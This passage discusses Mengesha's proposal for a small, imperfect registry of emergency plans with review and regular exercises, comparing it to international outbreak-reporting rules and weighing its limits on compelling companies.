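Mengesha replies to such objections that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later. It could start in one country with a few scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. He compares this with the international rules for reporting disease outbreaks, which countries adopted before many of them could fully carry them out. Nobody has tested the registry, so its benefits are still only predicted. But a small version would cost little, and rehearsing who calls whom would help in an ordinary cyberattack, so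 the registry is a plausible low-regret measure. It would not make any company take the expensive step in its plan. A government would need the power to order that step and enough confidence in the evidence to use that power.
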